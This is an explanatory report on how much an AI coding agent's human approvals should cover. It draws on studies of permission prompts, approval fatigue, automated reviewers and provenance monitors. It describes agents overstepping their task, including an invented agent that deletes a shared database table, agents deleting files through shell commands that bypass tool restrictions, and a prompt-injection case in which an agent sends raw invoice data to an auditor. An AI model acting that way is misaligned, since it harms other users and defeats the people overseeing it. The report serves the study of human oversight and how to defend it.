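# How much an AI agent should submit for approval at once: single actions, edits, or whole batches

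## What a single approval can cover

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs, query databases and send messages. Many agents stop at certain points and wait for a person to say yes or no. The approval unit is whatever one such answer covers, which may be a single command, a small edit, a written plan, or a whole set of finished changes. Its size matters because human attention is limited. Small units let a person stop one bad step, but they require many answers, and people tend to check less carefully as similar questions pile up (approval fatigue). Large units require few answers, but a fault can go unnoticed among a lot of sound work.

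Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents have many users and leave good records. Most of the vocabulary comes from there too.

### From a request to a batch of changes

The model inside an agent produces only text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to actions. The model writes a tool call, a structured request for one operation, such as reading a file or running a command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session. Before executing a call, the harness can show the user a permission prompt and wait for approval.

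Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, lists six steps the agent might take when asked to fix failing tests, only one of which changes any code. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again.

Real sessions run longer. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from the cloud agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The sessions averaged 45.6 tool calls each. File operations made up 39.9% of the calls, and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, made up another 37.4%. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers logs from developers who opted in to recording. It includes about 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user prompts, or roughly nine calls per prompt. More than 45%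 of the calls were shell commands, most of which did routine work on files and version history. But a shell command can do nearly anything the user can do, and its effects may not show up in the project's files.

When the agent changes files, the person can review a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. A diff is divided into hunks, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines. Git, the version control program most software projects use, can accept part of a file's changes and leave out the rest, so a person can approve each hunk separately.

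A hunk is a somewhat arbitrary unit, because a matching program decides where it begins and ends. The GNU diff manual gives the example of a three-line file, a, b, c, whose lines are reversed. If the program treats c as unchanged, one hunk deletes a and b above it and another adds b and a below it. If it treats b as unchanged, each of the two hunks replaces a single line. In the first case, someone who accepted the deletion and rejected the addition would be left with a file containing only c, which nobody intended.

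Hunks belong to files, and the changed files together form a batch, which a person accepts or rejects as a whole. The usual batch in programming is the pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared project. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes one tab that shows the diff and another that shows the results of automated tests. Richards and colleagues point out that the pull request doesn't show which files the agent read or which commands it ran. That information is only in the agent's log.

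Some agents also write a plan first. Approving the plan means agreeing to a description of the intended work before there is any work to inspect.

### Actions and edits

An edit to a file has little effect until somebody runs, merges or publishes the text, and a person can review it afterwards and usually restore the old version. An action, such as sending an email, deleting a record or making a payment, takes effect when it runs. If the agent asks about it afterwards, the person learns what happened but can no longer prevent it.

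Only some of an agent's tool calls can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can rewind the edit. Anthropic notes that actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems can't be rewound this way. According to its page on checkpoints, rewinding covers changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes it makes to files through shell commands. The user can therefore rewind an edit that empties a file, but if the agent deletes the same file with a shell command, the user needs a copy from somewhere else to recover it.

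Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing file access, of which 207 described either confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, 31% of those cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved full or partial permanent loss. People rarely post about mistakes they undid in seconds, so these shares describe reported incidents, not agent errors in general. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project, into system files, personal files or passwords and keys, where a diff of the project would not show it.

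The line between an edit and an action depends on the system. YoloFS, a filesystem built by the same researchers, holds back every change to files, including changes made by shell commands, until the user commits them. This lets the user review a deletion on their own disk much as they would an edit, though it can't undo the leak of a password. Conversely, an edit to a settings file that a running server reloads automatically takes effect as soon as the agent saves it, so it is effectively an action.

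### An invented example

The following example is invented and recurs throughout. A developer asks an agent to upgrade the library that an online shop uses to take payments. The agent makes 40 tool calls, slightly fewer than the average in *AgentLogs*, and submits the resulting 23 hunks in 6 files as one pull request.

Partway through, the tests fail on old records in a test database, and the agent runs a command that deletes the whole table. Other teams share that database. The deletion is overreach, an action beyond what the user requested or authorized. It doesn't appear in the diff because it changes none of the project's files. One of the diff's 23 hunks also wrongly removes a validation check that refused payments with negative amounts, and the tests pass without it.

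| Approval unit | Number in the example | Could it reveal the deleted table? | Could it reveal the removed check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 40, if none are exempt | Yes, before the deletion | Yes, in the call that makes the edit |
| Hunk | 23 | No | Yes |
| File | 6 | No | Yes, next to the file's other hunks |
| Pull request | 1 | No | Yes, as one hunk among 23 |
| Plan | 1 | Only if the plan mentions clearing the table | Only if the plan mentions dropping the check |

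A reviewer won't discover the deleted database table from the pull request, however carefully they read it. A "yes" in this report's table means only that the evidence is in front of the reviewer, and sometimes even that overstates what they can see. Zhong and colleagues describe a permission prompt for an ordinary build command in a project that contains a malicious component. The command looks innocuous, but when it runs, the component copies the user's login key and alters the user's system settings. The prompt displays the command, and the person has to work out its effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the payment example, a command that explicitly deletes a table would worry most developers, but it wouldn't show them that other teams rely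 on that table.

An approval process can produce two kinds of error. A missed problem is a faulty item that goes ahead, either because a person approved it or because nobody was asked to approve it. This happens if the developer merges the pull request without noticing the missing check. A false alarm is a sound item that a person or an automatic check treats as faulty, such as a harmless hunk rejected because it looks odd. Rejecting the entire pull request over the missing check is neither kind of error, because the judgement is right, but it delays 22 sound hunks along with the bad one.

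The two errors need separate counts because faulty items are usually rare. Two of the 40 calls in the example are faulty: the deletion and the edit that drops the check. A developer who approves everything without reading is right on 38 of the 40, an accuracy of 95%, but misses both faulty calls. A very careful developer who wrongly stops just 5% of sound calls will interrupt harmless work about twice per task.

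### What a design has to settle

Anyone who builds an approval step has to decide how much each approval covers, whether the agent asks before or after it acts, and which items are exempt. These choices affect one another. Asking afterward suits edits, since the person can still undo them, but for the deleted table, only asking beforehand would have helped.

One product can offer several combinations. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several in Claude Code. Manual mode asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. "Accept edits" mode allows edits in the working folder without asking, for people who would rather read the diff afterwards. Plan mode normally blocks edits to source files until the user approves a written plan, and the user then chooses whether to review the later edits one at a time. The modes do not separate actions from edits exactly, because "accept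 edits" also allows some common shell commands in the working folder. These include the command that deletes files, and the rewind feature does not restore what a shell command deletes.

Reading is the most common exemption from approval, although files can contain secrets. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system whose agents help scientists run large computations and can inspect logs and documentation without approval. By default, the user must confirm every computation before an agent submits it, even after turning off confirmation for routine shell commands. The designers in effect require approval for a consequential action, meaning one that is hard to undo, is costly, or affects things outside the agent's workspace.

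Coding agents differ on whether file edits need approval. Zhong and colleagues compared the rules that six agents applied to their built-in file tools. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code asked before writing inside the project, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor did not. On those settings, only the first three would have asked before making the edit that removes the validation check. Users add their own exemptions through standing rules, such as "Always allow this command". A standing rule is a decision made once that allows, blocks or queries every later action of the same kind.

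### What 21 products asked people to approve

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen used runtime approval, meaning the agent pauses while a person decides. Sixteen let people limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules in advance. Many products did all three.

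Single commands and single tool calls were the dominant unit. Claude Code prompted for shell commands, Manus for terminal commands, and ChatGPT for calls to outside services. Other units turned up less often:

- a diff of a file change, in Claude Code;
- a plan followed by a pull request, in Devin;
- a request for wider access, when Codex or Gemini CLI reached the edge of what its settings allowed;
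- one grant for a whole session, in Copilot CLI.

Bundles of related operations under one answer appeared in a research prototype, IsolateGPT.

The survey draws on public documentation, so it covers which options the products offered but not how often people used them. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second did spot checks. Part of the survey is also out of date. In April, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of its paid plans would start with an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person.

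The survey's remark about information has held up better. Diffs and plans gave people the most information, but approvals that included them were rarer. The most common prompt, for a single command, typically showed little more than the command's raw text.

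## Approving every tool call

The smallest approval unit in common use is the single tool call. Usually not every call needs approval, since reads are often exempt, but the prompt works in much the same way for the calls that do.

### One prompt from start to finish

Claude Code's Manual mode illustrates the sequence, though an automated reviewer has replaced it as the default on most paid plans. When the model requests a shell command, the harness first compares it with the user's standing rules. It checks the rules that block, then those that require a prompt, then those that allow, and applies the first match. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, normally run without a prompt. If the harness can't fully parse a command, it prompts the user. Anthropic points out that the harness, not the model, enforces all this. Written instructions may therefore change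 what the model attempts without changing what the harness permits.

If no rule or exemption allows the command, the harness pauses and shows a prompt. The example in the documentation has a heading identifying it as a shell command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and the command itself, `npm test`. The person can say no, say yes, say yes and stop similar questions, or say yes and hand later decisions to the automated reviewer.

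If the person approves a tool call, the command runs and the harness sends the output back to the model. On most prompts the person can also attach a comment. If they approve with a comment, the model receives it only after the command has run, too late to change that command. If they refuse with a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to continue. In the main conversation, refusing without a comment ends the agent's turn, and the agent waits for the person.

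In the payment example, the prompt for the deletion would show a command that removes a table. The developer could answer no and add "use a fresh copy of the test database". The agent would lose one step and keep the rest of its work.

Developers who build their own products on Claude Code's harness can also have the application alter a tool call before approving it, for instance by restricting the path it touches. The harness then runs the altered version.

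### When several calls wait at once

A model can request several tool calls in one turn. The documentation for LangChain, a framework for building agents, gives an example of a turn in which the model asks to read data, write a file and run a database command. The developer has marked the last two for review.

In the framework's default "batched" mode, the agent pauses before any of the three calls runs. The framework presents the two marked calls in one list, and the application returns a list of decisions in the same order. In "per-call" mode, the read runs immediately and each marked call pauses separately, so the person can answer one and leave the other waiting. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

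In batched mode, the person still answers yes or no to each call, so the unit of approval is still the single call. Batching changes how many calls the person sees together and how easily an answer can be attached to the wrong call. Batched answers are matched to calls by their order in a list, so they must stay in that order, whereas per-call mode matches each answer to an identifier.

The approval mechanism can fail without the reviewer noticing. If an application sends several answers together in per-call mode and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their prompts still appear to be waiting. Answering those prompts again runs the tools a second time, which could duplicate a payment. Developers can also write a condition that decides which calls need review, and the framework evaluates it again when the agent resumes. LangChain warns that if the condition now exempts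 a call, the tool runs even though the reviewer rejected it.

The application partly determines how many questions reach a person. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar cycle, in which the software records a pending call instead of executing it, saves the state of the run, and resumes once the application has approved or rejected the call. The sample code collects all the pending calls and approves them in a loop, without asking anyone. A product could put a single "approve all" button in front of that loop, and the framework would then record several approvals even though the person had answered only once.

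Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* explains how developers using its software hosting platform can hold a task for months while it awaits approval, without keeping the agent running. By then the facts behind the request may have changed. For example, someone who approved an order at Monday's price may not accept Friday's. LangChain therefore advises developers to check prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before carrying out the approved action.

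### Stopping an effect before it happens

The strength of approving every tool call is that the prompt appears after the agent has chosen an exact command but before the command runs.

Approving every tool call matters most when nobody can reverse the effects. Of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 17% involved leaked secrets, such as passwords and login keys. The owner of a leaked key can replace it, but can't take back the leaked copy.

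Refusing a tool call blocks only that call. The agent may reach the same result with a different command, and the person can refuse that command only if it also triggers a prompt. In 77 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found what they call a shell loophole, where the harness restricted its own file tools but not shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could delete it through the shell. Those restrictions were automatic, but an agent can get around a human refusal in the same way. Someone who wants to forbid an outcome has to say so in a comment or a rule.

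### Commands that do not reveal their effects

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Inattention doesn't explain every fault they miss, because a person who read every prompt carefully would still miss some.

The 290 reports give some idea of how this happens. They date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses, and 205 of them are GitHub issues. Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes by who or what had failed, and a report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 cases, for example by pursuing the wrong goal. Weak or badly fitting safeguards in the harness contributed to 218, and failures in user review contributed to 105.

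Those 105 reports describe two different problems. In 80, the researchers classed the action as auto-approved, typically because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything without asking. In 31, they classed the approval as uninformative, meaning the prompt gave the person too little information to judge the action. The counts add to 111, so six reports fall under both.

The larger number is weak evidence of how well people judge prompts, because there was generally no prompt to judge. It is some evidence of the burden of constant prompts, since the researchers argue that users turn prompts off to avoid hundreds of them per session. The 31 uninformative approvals are the cases relevant to an attentive reviewer.

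Neither count is a failure rate, because nobody files a report when a prompt works and the developer rejects the action. The labelling was also partly automated. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. The study shows that uninformative approvals occur and lead to harm, but not how often a typical user encounters one.

Two of its examples show how poorly a command's appearance can indicate its effect. In one, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt for this one-word change displays a dense line of shell code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement, and searches the file for both the old and the new word. In the other, the prompt shows `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking instruction to run a script. Approving it permits whatever the script contains, but the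 prompt doesn't show the script's contents.

A conscientious reviewer could read the script first. That helps if the script is short and self-contained, but scripts can call other scripts, and a build can run code from components the developer has never looked at. Reading all of this code would take far longer than answering a prompt and, for many builds, longer than the task.

Sometimes the only visible sign that a command is dangerous is a single character. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but in a shell an unquoted tilde means the user's home directory, so the command deleted that instead. A reviewer who knew the convention and was looking for it could have spotted the danger in the command. A one-line description such as "Delete the stray file" would have accurately described the agent's intention without revealing the danger.

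Showing more of the command won't fix this. YoloFS, the researchers' own filesystem, instead seeks approval for single file accesses within a command, and most accesses don't trigger a prompt. Because it holds back changes to files anyway, it can let an ordinary build command run without approval. If a script inside the build then tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS blocks the attempt and prompts the user to decide whether the program may read that file. The user can decide this without understanding the build.

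The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it without help. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed on hold so the user could reject them. The system covers only effects on files, so it would not protect the shared database in the payment example, which is on another machine.

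### Acceptable steps, forbidden result

Even if every command does exactly what it appears to do, approving calls one at a time can still go wrong, because several calls together can produce a result the person has forbidden, even though no single call does.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* illustrates this with invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads the invoices and a note from a vendor, in which somebody has planted instructions (prompt injection). The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv, then requests approval to send that file to the auditor.

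The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the auditor expects a report. The reviewer who approves the call has correctly checked the tool, the address and the file name, but has still released the data that the user wanted to keep private.

The user has no obvious reason to stop the agent at the earlier steps either. Reading invoices and a vendor's note is part of the job. Copying raw rows into a file on the user's own machine doesn't break the rule, which concerns what goes to the auditor. Sending that file to the auditor does break it, but the approval prompt for that step shows only the sending, without the rule or the earlier copying.

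The paper calls this a cumulative violation. By contrast, a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself. Asking for approval more often doesn't solve the problem, because a cumulative violation isn't visible in any single call. A reviewer with a good memory who approved all the earlier calls might connect them, but the connection may span a dozen steps, and the early ones are often reads that are exempt from approval.

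### What reviewers did with more evidence

The researchers then tested whether a better prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half about safe requests and half about requests that broke the user's restriction. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Two thirds of the violations were cumulative and one third were local.

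The conventional approval prompt gave a short description of the pending action. A second version added the exact details of the call. The third added the user's original restriction and a full log of events in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked them. It quoted the restriction, showed the pending call, and stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, roughly that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The reviewer could open the events behind that statement. The interface never indicated whether the action was a violation.

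| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Restriction and linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The prompt in the second row is about as good as one limited to the call can be. It showed reviewers exactly what the agent would do, and they still approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests. Some of those approvals must be ordinary errors, since a third of the violations were visible in the call. Adding the restriction and the history to the prompt lowered the approval rate to 32.5%.

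It is unclear whether linking the evidence reduces unsafe approvals more than a plain log does. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so linking may help considerably or make no difference. The design was meant for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, but reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with either interface.

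The extra evidence took time to read, so the median decision was 16.9 seconds slower with linked evidence than with the short description, and 22.3 seconds slower with the log. If all 40 calls in the payment example needed a decision at those speeds, the developer would spend about 11 minutes with short descriptions, 22 with linked evidence and 26 with logs. These figures are rough, since checking whether a test run may proceed is surely quicker than tracing an invoice.

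Reviewers with more evidence also turned down more safe requests. At the rates in the table, a developer would wrongly stop about three of the 38 sound calls when shown short descriptions and about five when shown linked evidence. Some of that caution probably came from the experiment, in which half the requests were bad. A real agent's requests are mostly fine, and people who rarely see a bad one may grow less careful than these volunteers. The study had only 20 people per interface and no analysis plan registered in advance, so I would trust the broad fall from 55.0% more than any single step within it.

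### What no single call contains

Software has the same limit as people. The linked interface relied on a monitor that records where each file came from. When an agent builds a file from several inputs, the new file inherits the recorded history of all of them, so report.csv carries the label of the raw invoice rows wherever it goes. In a separate test without human reviewers, the full monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without its running record of earlier events, it caught 16.

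With the record, the monitor could also block calls by itself. Two agents built on small, older models carried out 52 and 58 forbidden effects in 120 attacks each, and blocking cut those numbers to 6 and 7. Blocking also reduced the number of legitimate tasks each agent completed by four out of 120. But the monitor needs a full record of the agent's activity. When some events were missing, it caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations.

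Better records can therefore supply much of the history that a single call lacks, and a filesystem like YoloFS can show some of the hidden effects. But neither can trigger a prompt for something the agent never does. If the agent in the payment example skips a backup or never writes a test for negative amounts, there is no call for the developer to approve or refuse. The developer can notice such a gap only by comparing all the work with what the task required.

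## How repeated prompts affect the reviewer's attention

The volunteers in the invoice study made 12 decisions each. According to Anthropic, developers who approve an agent's actions one at a time make dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work. Nearly all of those requests are harmless, and there are enough of them for approval fatigue to set in.

### What approval rates leave open

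Users approve almost everything that agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Of the agent's tool calls, 15.8% triggered a prompt, and users said yes to 97.1% of those prompts. At those rates, a 40-call task like the payment upgrade would produce about six prompts, and the developer would refuse one prompt roughly every five or six tasks.

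Both companies treat the high approval rate as a warning sign. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but infers that many users approve them by reflex. Elsewhere it cites the 93% figure alongside the claim that users give each approval less attention the more approvals they see. Both claims may be true, but an approval rate can't establish them, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

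Suppose that 1,000 prompts include 30 bad requests. Three very different reviewers could then have the same approval rate.

| Reviewer | Bad requests approved | Sound requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 97% |
| Catches half the bad requests | 15 of 30 | 15 of 970 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | about 29 of 30 | about 29 of 970 | 97% |

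In general, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *m* the share of bad requests that the reviewer approves, and *f* the share of sound requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b* × *m*

A company can count approvals, but it can't work out any of the three quantities on the right from that count alone. When bad requests are rare, the reviewer's attention has very little effect on the approval rate. If *b* is 0.5%, the approval rates of a reviewer who catches every bad request and one who catches none will differ by half a percentage point, provided they refuse sound requests equally often.

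The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Refusals fell by more than half, possibly because users paid less attention, because the agent proposed fewer unwanted commands, or because the mix of users and prompts changed. The rates also leave out everyone who has turned prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips prompts, and as of June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that exempts some shell commands. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions began with every tool trusted. Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject, but a plan contains more to disagree with.

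To measure *m*, somebody has to know which requests are bad. The usual way is to plant them.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

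The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that it allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
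| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People would have caught few of the commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. If every command had needed approval from both, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. But even near the start, testers approved about five in every six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work.

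Anthropic sells the product that includes the automated reviewer, and it published these results in the article announcing that reviewer as the default. The article describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, and it does not report how often people or the software blocked safe commands in the experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 planted commands. The omission matters more for the comparison between people and software than for the 13.6% that people caught, since people who approved 86% of dangerous commands were evidently not blocking everything.

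The testers may also have been less careful than they would be at work. They weren't in their own projects, so they had no code, customers or passwords to lose, and being paid to complete the study gave them a reason to move quickly. Knowing about the evaluation could instead have made them more careful. The net effect is unknown, but developers at work would have to be far more careful than the testers for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard. Even if they were three times as likely to catch the command, they would still approve it 59% of the time.

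The decline from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Each session had only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different sessions and don't show how the same person's attention changed. People who approve quickly may get through more prompts, which would make careless reviewers overrepresented among those who had already seen 50. Long sessions may also have involved harder or duller work. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers had passed 50 prompts when the command appeared, or how the vendor chose when to show it. A better test would have everyone answer the same number of prompts and place the dangerous one early or late at random.

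Commenting on the results on his blog, software developer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

### A game with many threats

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) uses data from more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing to look for threats. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%.

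The setting explains at least some of that difference. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players had come to play a game about catching them. Even so, 7% of the players approved every prompt.

Players who caught more threats often did so by blocking many harmless commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files and is often run before a new build, 45% of the time. They blocked a command that points the package installer at a company's internal server 59% of the time. A developer who reviewed commands this way would often interrupt an agent's harmless work.

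How often players missed a threat depended heavily on what it looked like. They missed 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, and 35% of the commands that reached beyond the task, for example by displaying the user's cloud credentials. They most often missed `npm run analyze` (64.7%), which runs a script stored in the project. The script also sent data to an outside address, although the command's name suggests a harmless report.

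The prompt in the examples from Zhong and colleagues hid what a script would do, but this game displayed the script's contents in the agent's log, just above the prompt. Nearly two thirds of the players approved it anyway. Wauters found a pooled miss rate of 52.5% for the three threats of this kind, compared with 28.4% for the other commands in the same category, which sent data out or ran untrusted code. Evidently, people don't always read the evidence on the screen, at least when they are in a hurry.

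Wauters also looked for fatigue. Players' miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, whether they had completed many commands or few. But the average run had only about ten decisions, and Wauters acknowledges that players may have rushed as the clock ran out. The game is better evidence about which threats people overlook than about how attention declines over a working day.

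### Repetition and rarity

An agent's prompts are repetitive, and very few of them concern anything dangerous. Both conditions make people miss things, but for different reasons.

Repetition leads to habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, as when people stop hearing a ticking clock. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention to them. It also cites studies in which Android users showed limited attention to permission requests and limited understanding of them. The design of a warning affected how people responded, which suggests that presentation is part of the problem. An agent's prompts seem likely to cause habituation because they look much alike and the same answer dismisses nearly all of them.

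People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they are actively searching. Psychologists study this with visual search, in which a person looks for a target in a cluttered image. Wolfe and colleagues were the first to measure the effect. When they reduced the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport security staff. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases that contain a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks.

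One explanation is that people start to require more evidence before they report a target. After hundreds of images with no target, a searcher reasonably expects the next one to be empty too, and something faintly suspicious no longer seems enough to report. Psychologists call this a criterion shift. It reduces false alarms but increases misses, and it can happen even if the searcher can still see the target just as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A bored developer could easily both require more evidence before objecting to an agent's action and let their mind wander during the review.

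*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce how often people miss rare targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The one method that worked was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people whether they had answered correctly. It also raised false alarms, as you would expect if people had become readier to report a target but no better at distinguishing targets from everything else. If permission prompts work the same way, adding a compulsory delay or a second approver would probably help less than their designers hoped, and planting occasional fake threats would lead reviewers to refuse more sound work.

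That is far from certain, because judging a command differs from finding an object in a picture. A screener who sees a weapon in an X-ray knows it is a weapon, but a reviewer can read a command without knowing what it will do. The tests with agents reflect this difference. The invoice volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, while the players missed only a third of the threats, even though threats were rarer in the game. Most of the invoice violations depended on earlier steps, whereas many of the game's threats were visible in the command itself. None of these studies varied the share of bad requests while keeping the commands the same, so they can't show how much rarity alone causes reviewers to miss them.

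In ordinary use, bad requests are probably much rarer than in any of these tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public API were irreversible. Many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, will be what the user wanted. Suppose that one prompt in 500 is bad. A developer who answers six prompts per task would then see a bad one about every 83 tasks, or once every several weeks at three or four tasks a day, and would get used to approving requests in between.

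Removing harmless prompts could help with both problems if they are identified correctly, since reviewers would see fewer requests and a larger share of them would be ones that should be refused.

### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect that the true share is higher, because people were reporting on themselves.

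The interviews suggest how the habit forms. One person was quite worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Other things also influenced reviewers, and repetition didn't affect them all in the same way. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

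About 77% of the respondents also said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, which should have made even a skimming reviewer stop. If reviewers reliably caught such requests, skimming the rest would be sensible and a 97% approval rate would not be a concern. The testers were different people from the respondents and had less at stake, but it seems likely that many developers overestimate how well they will notice a dangerous request.

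Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its actions much more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

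Developers who inspected diffs were a partial exception. They were less likely to rubber-stamp four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though people who choose to read diffs may simply be more careful.

Of the surveyed developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish which way the influence runs. Hearing about accidents seems unlikely to make people careless, so perhaps people who approve freely see more go wrong.

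Both surveys recruited volunteers, largely through social media and professional contacts or a paid participant service, so their percentages may not hold for developers generally. Respondents also had to report their habits and how often they did things, which people judge poorly. But they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, and substantial numbers in both surveys admitted to it.

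Salerno and colleagues argue that software that learns from past approvals shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of a preference. If a person has clicked "allow" on the same kind of request 50 times, a system might reasonably infer that the person wants it allowed from now on, but some of those clicks may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. An agent that learned from the testers' approvals in Anthropic's experiment would have learned to run dangerous commands.

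### From approving to interrupting

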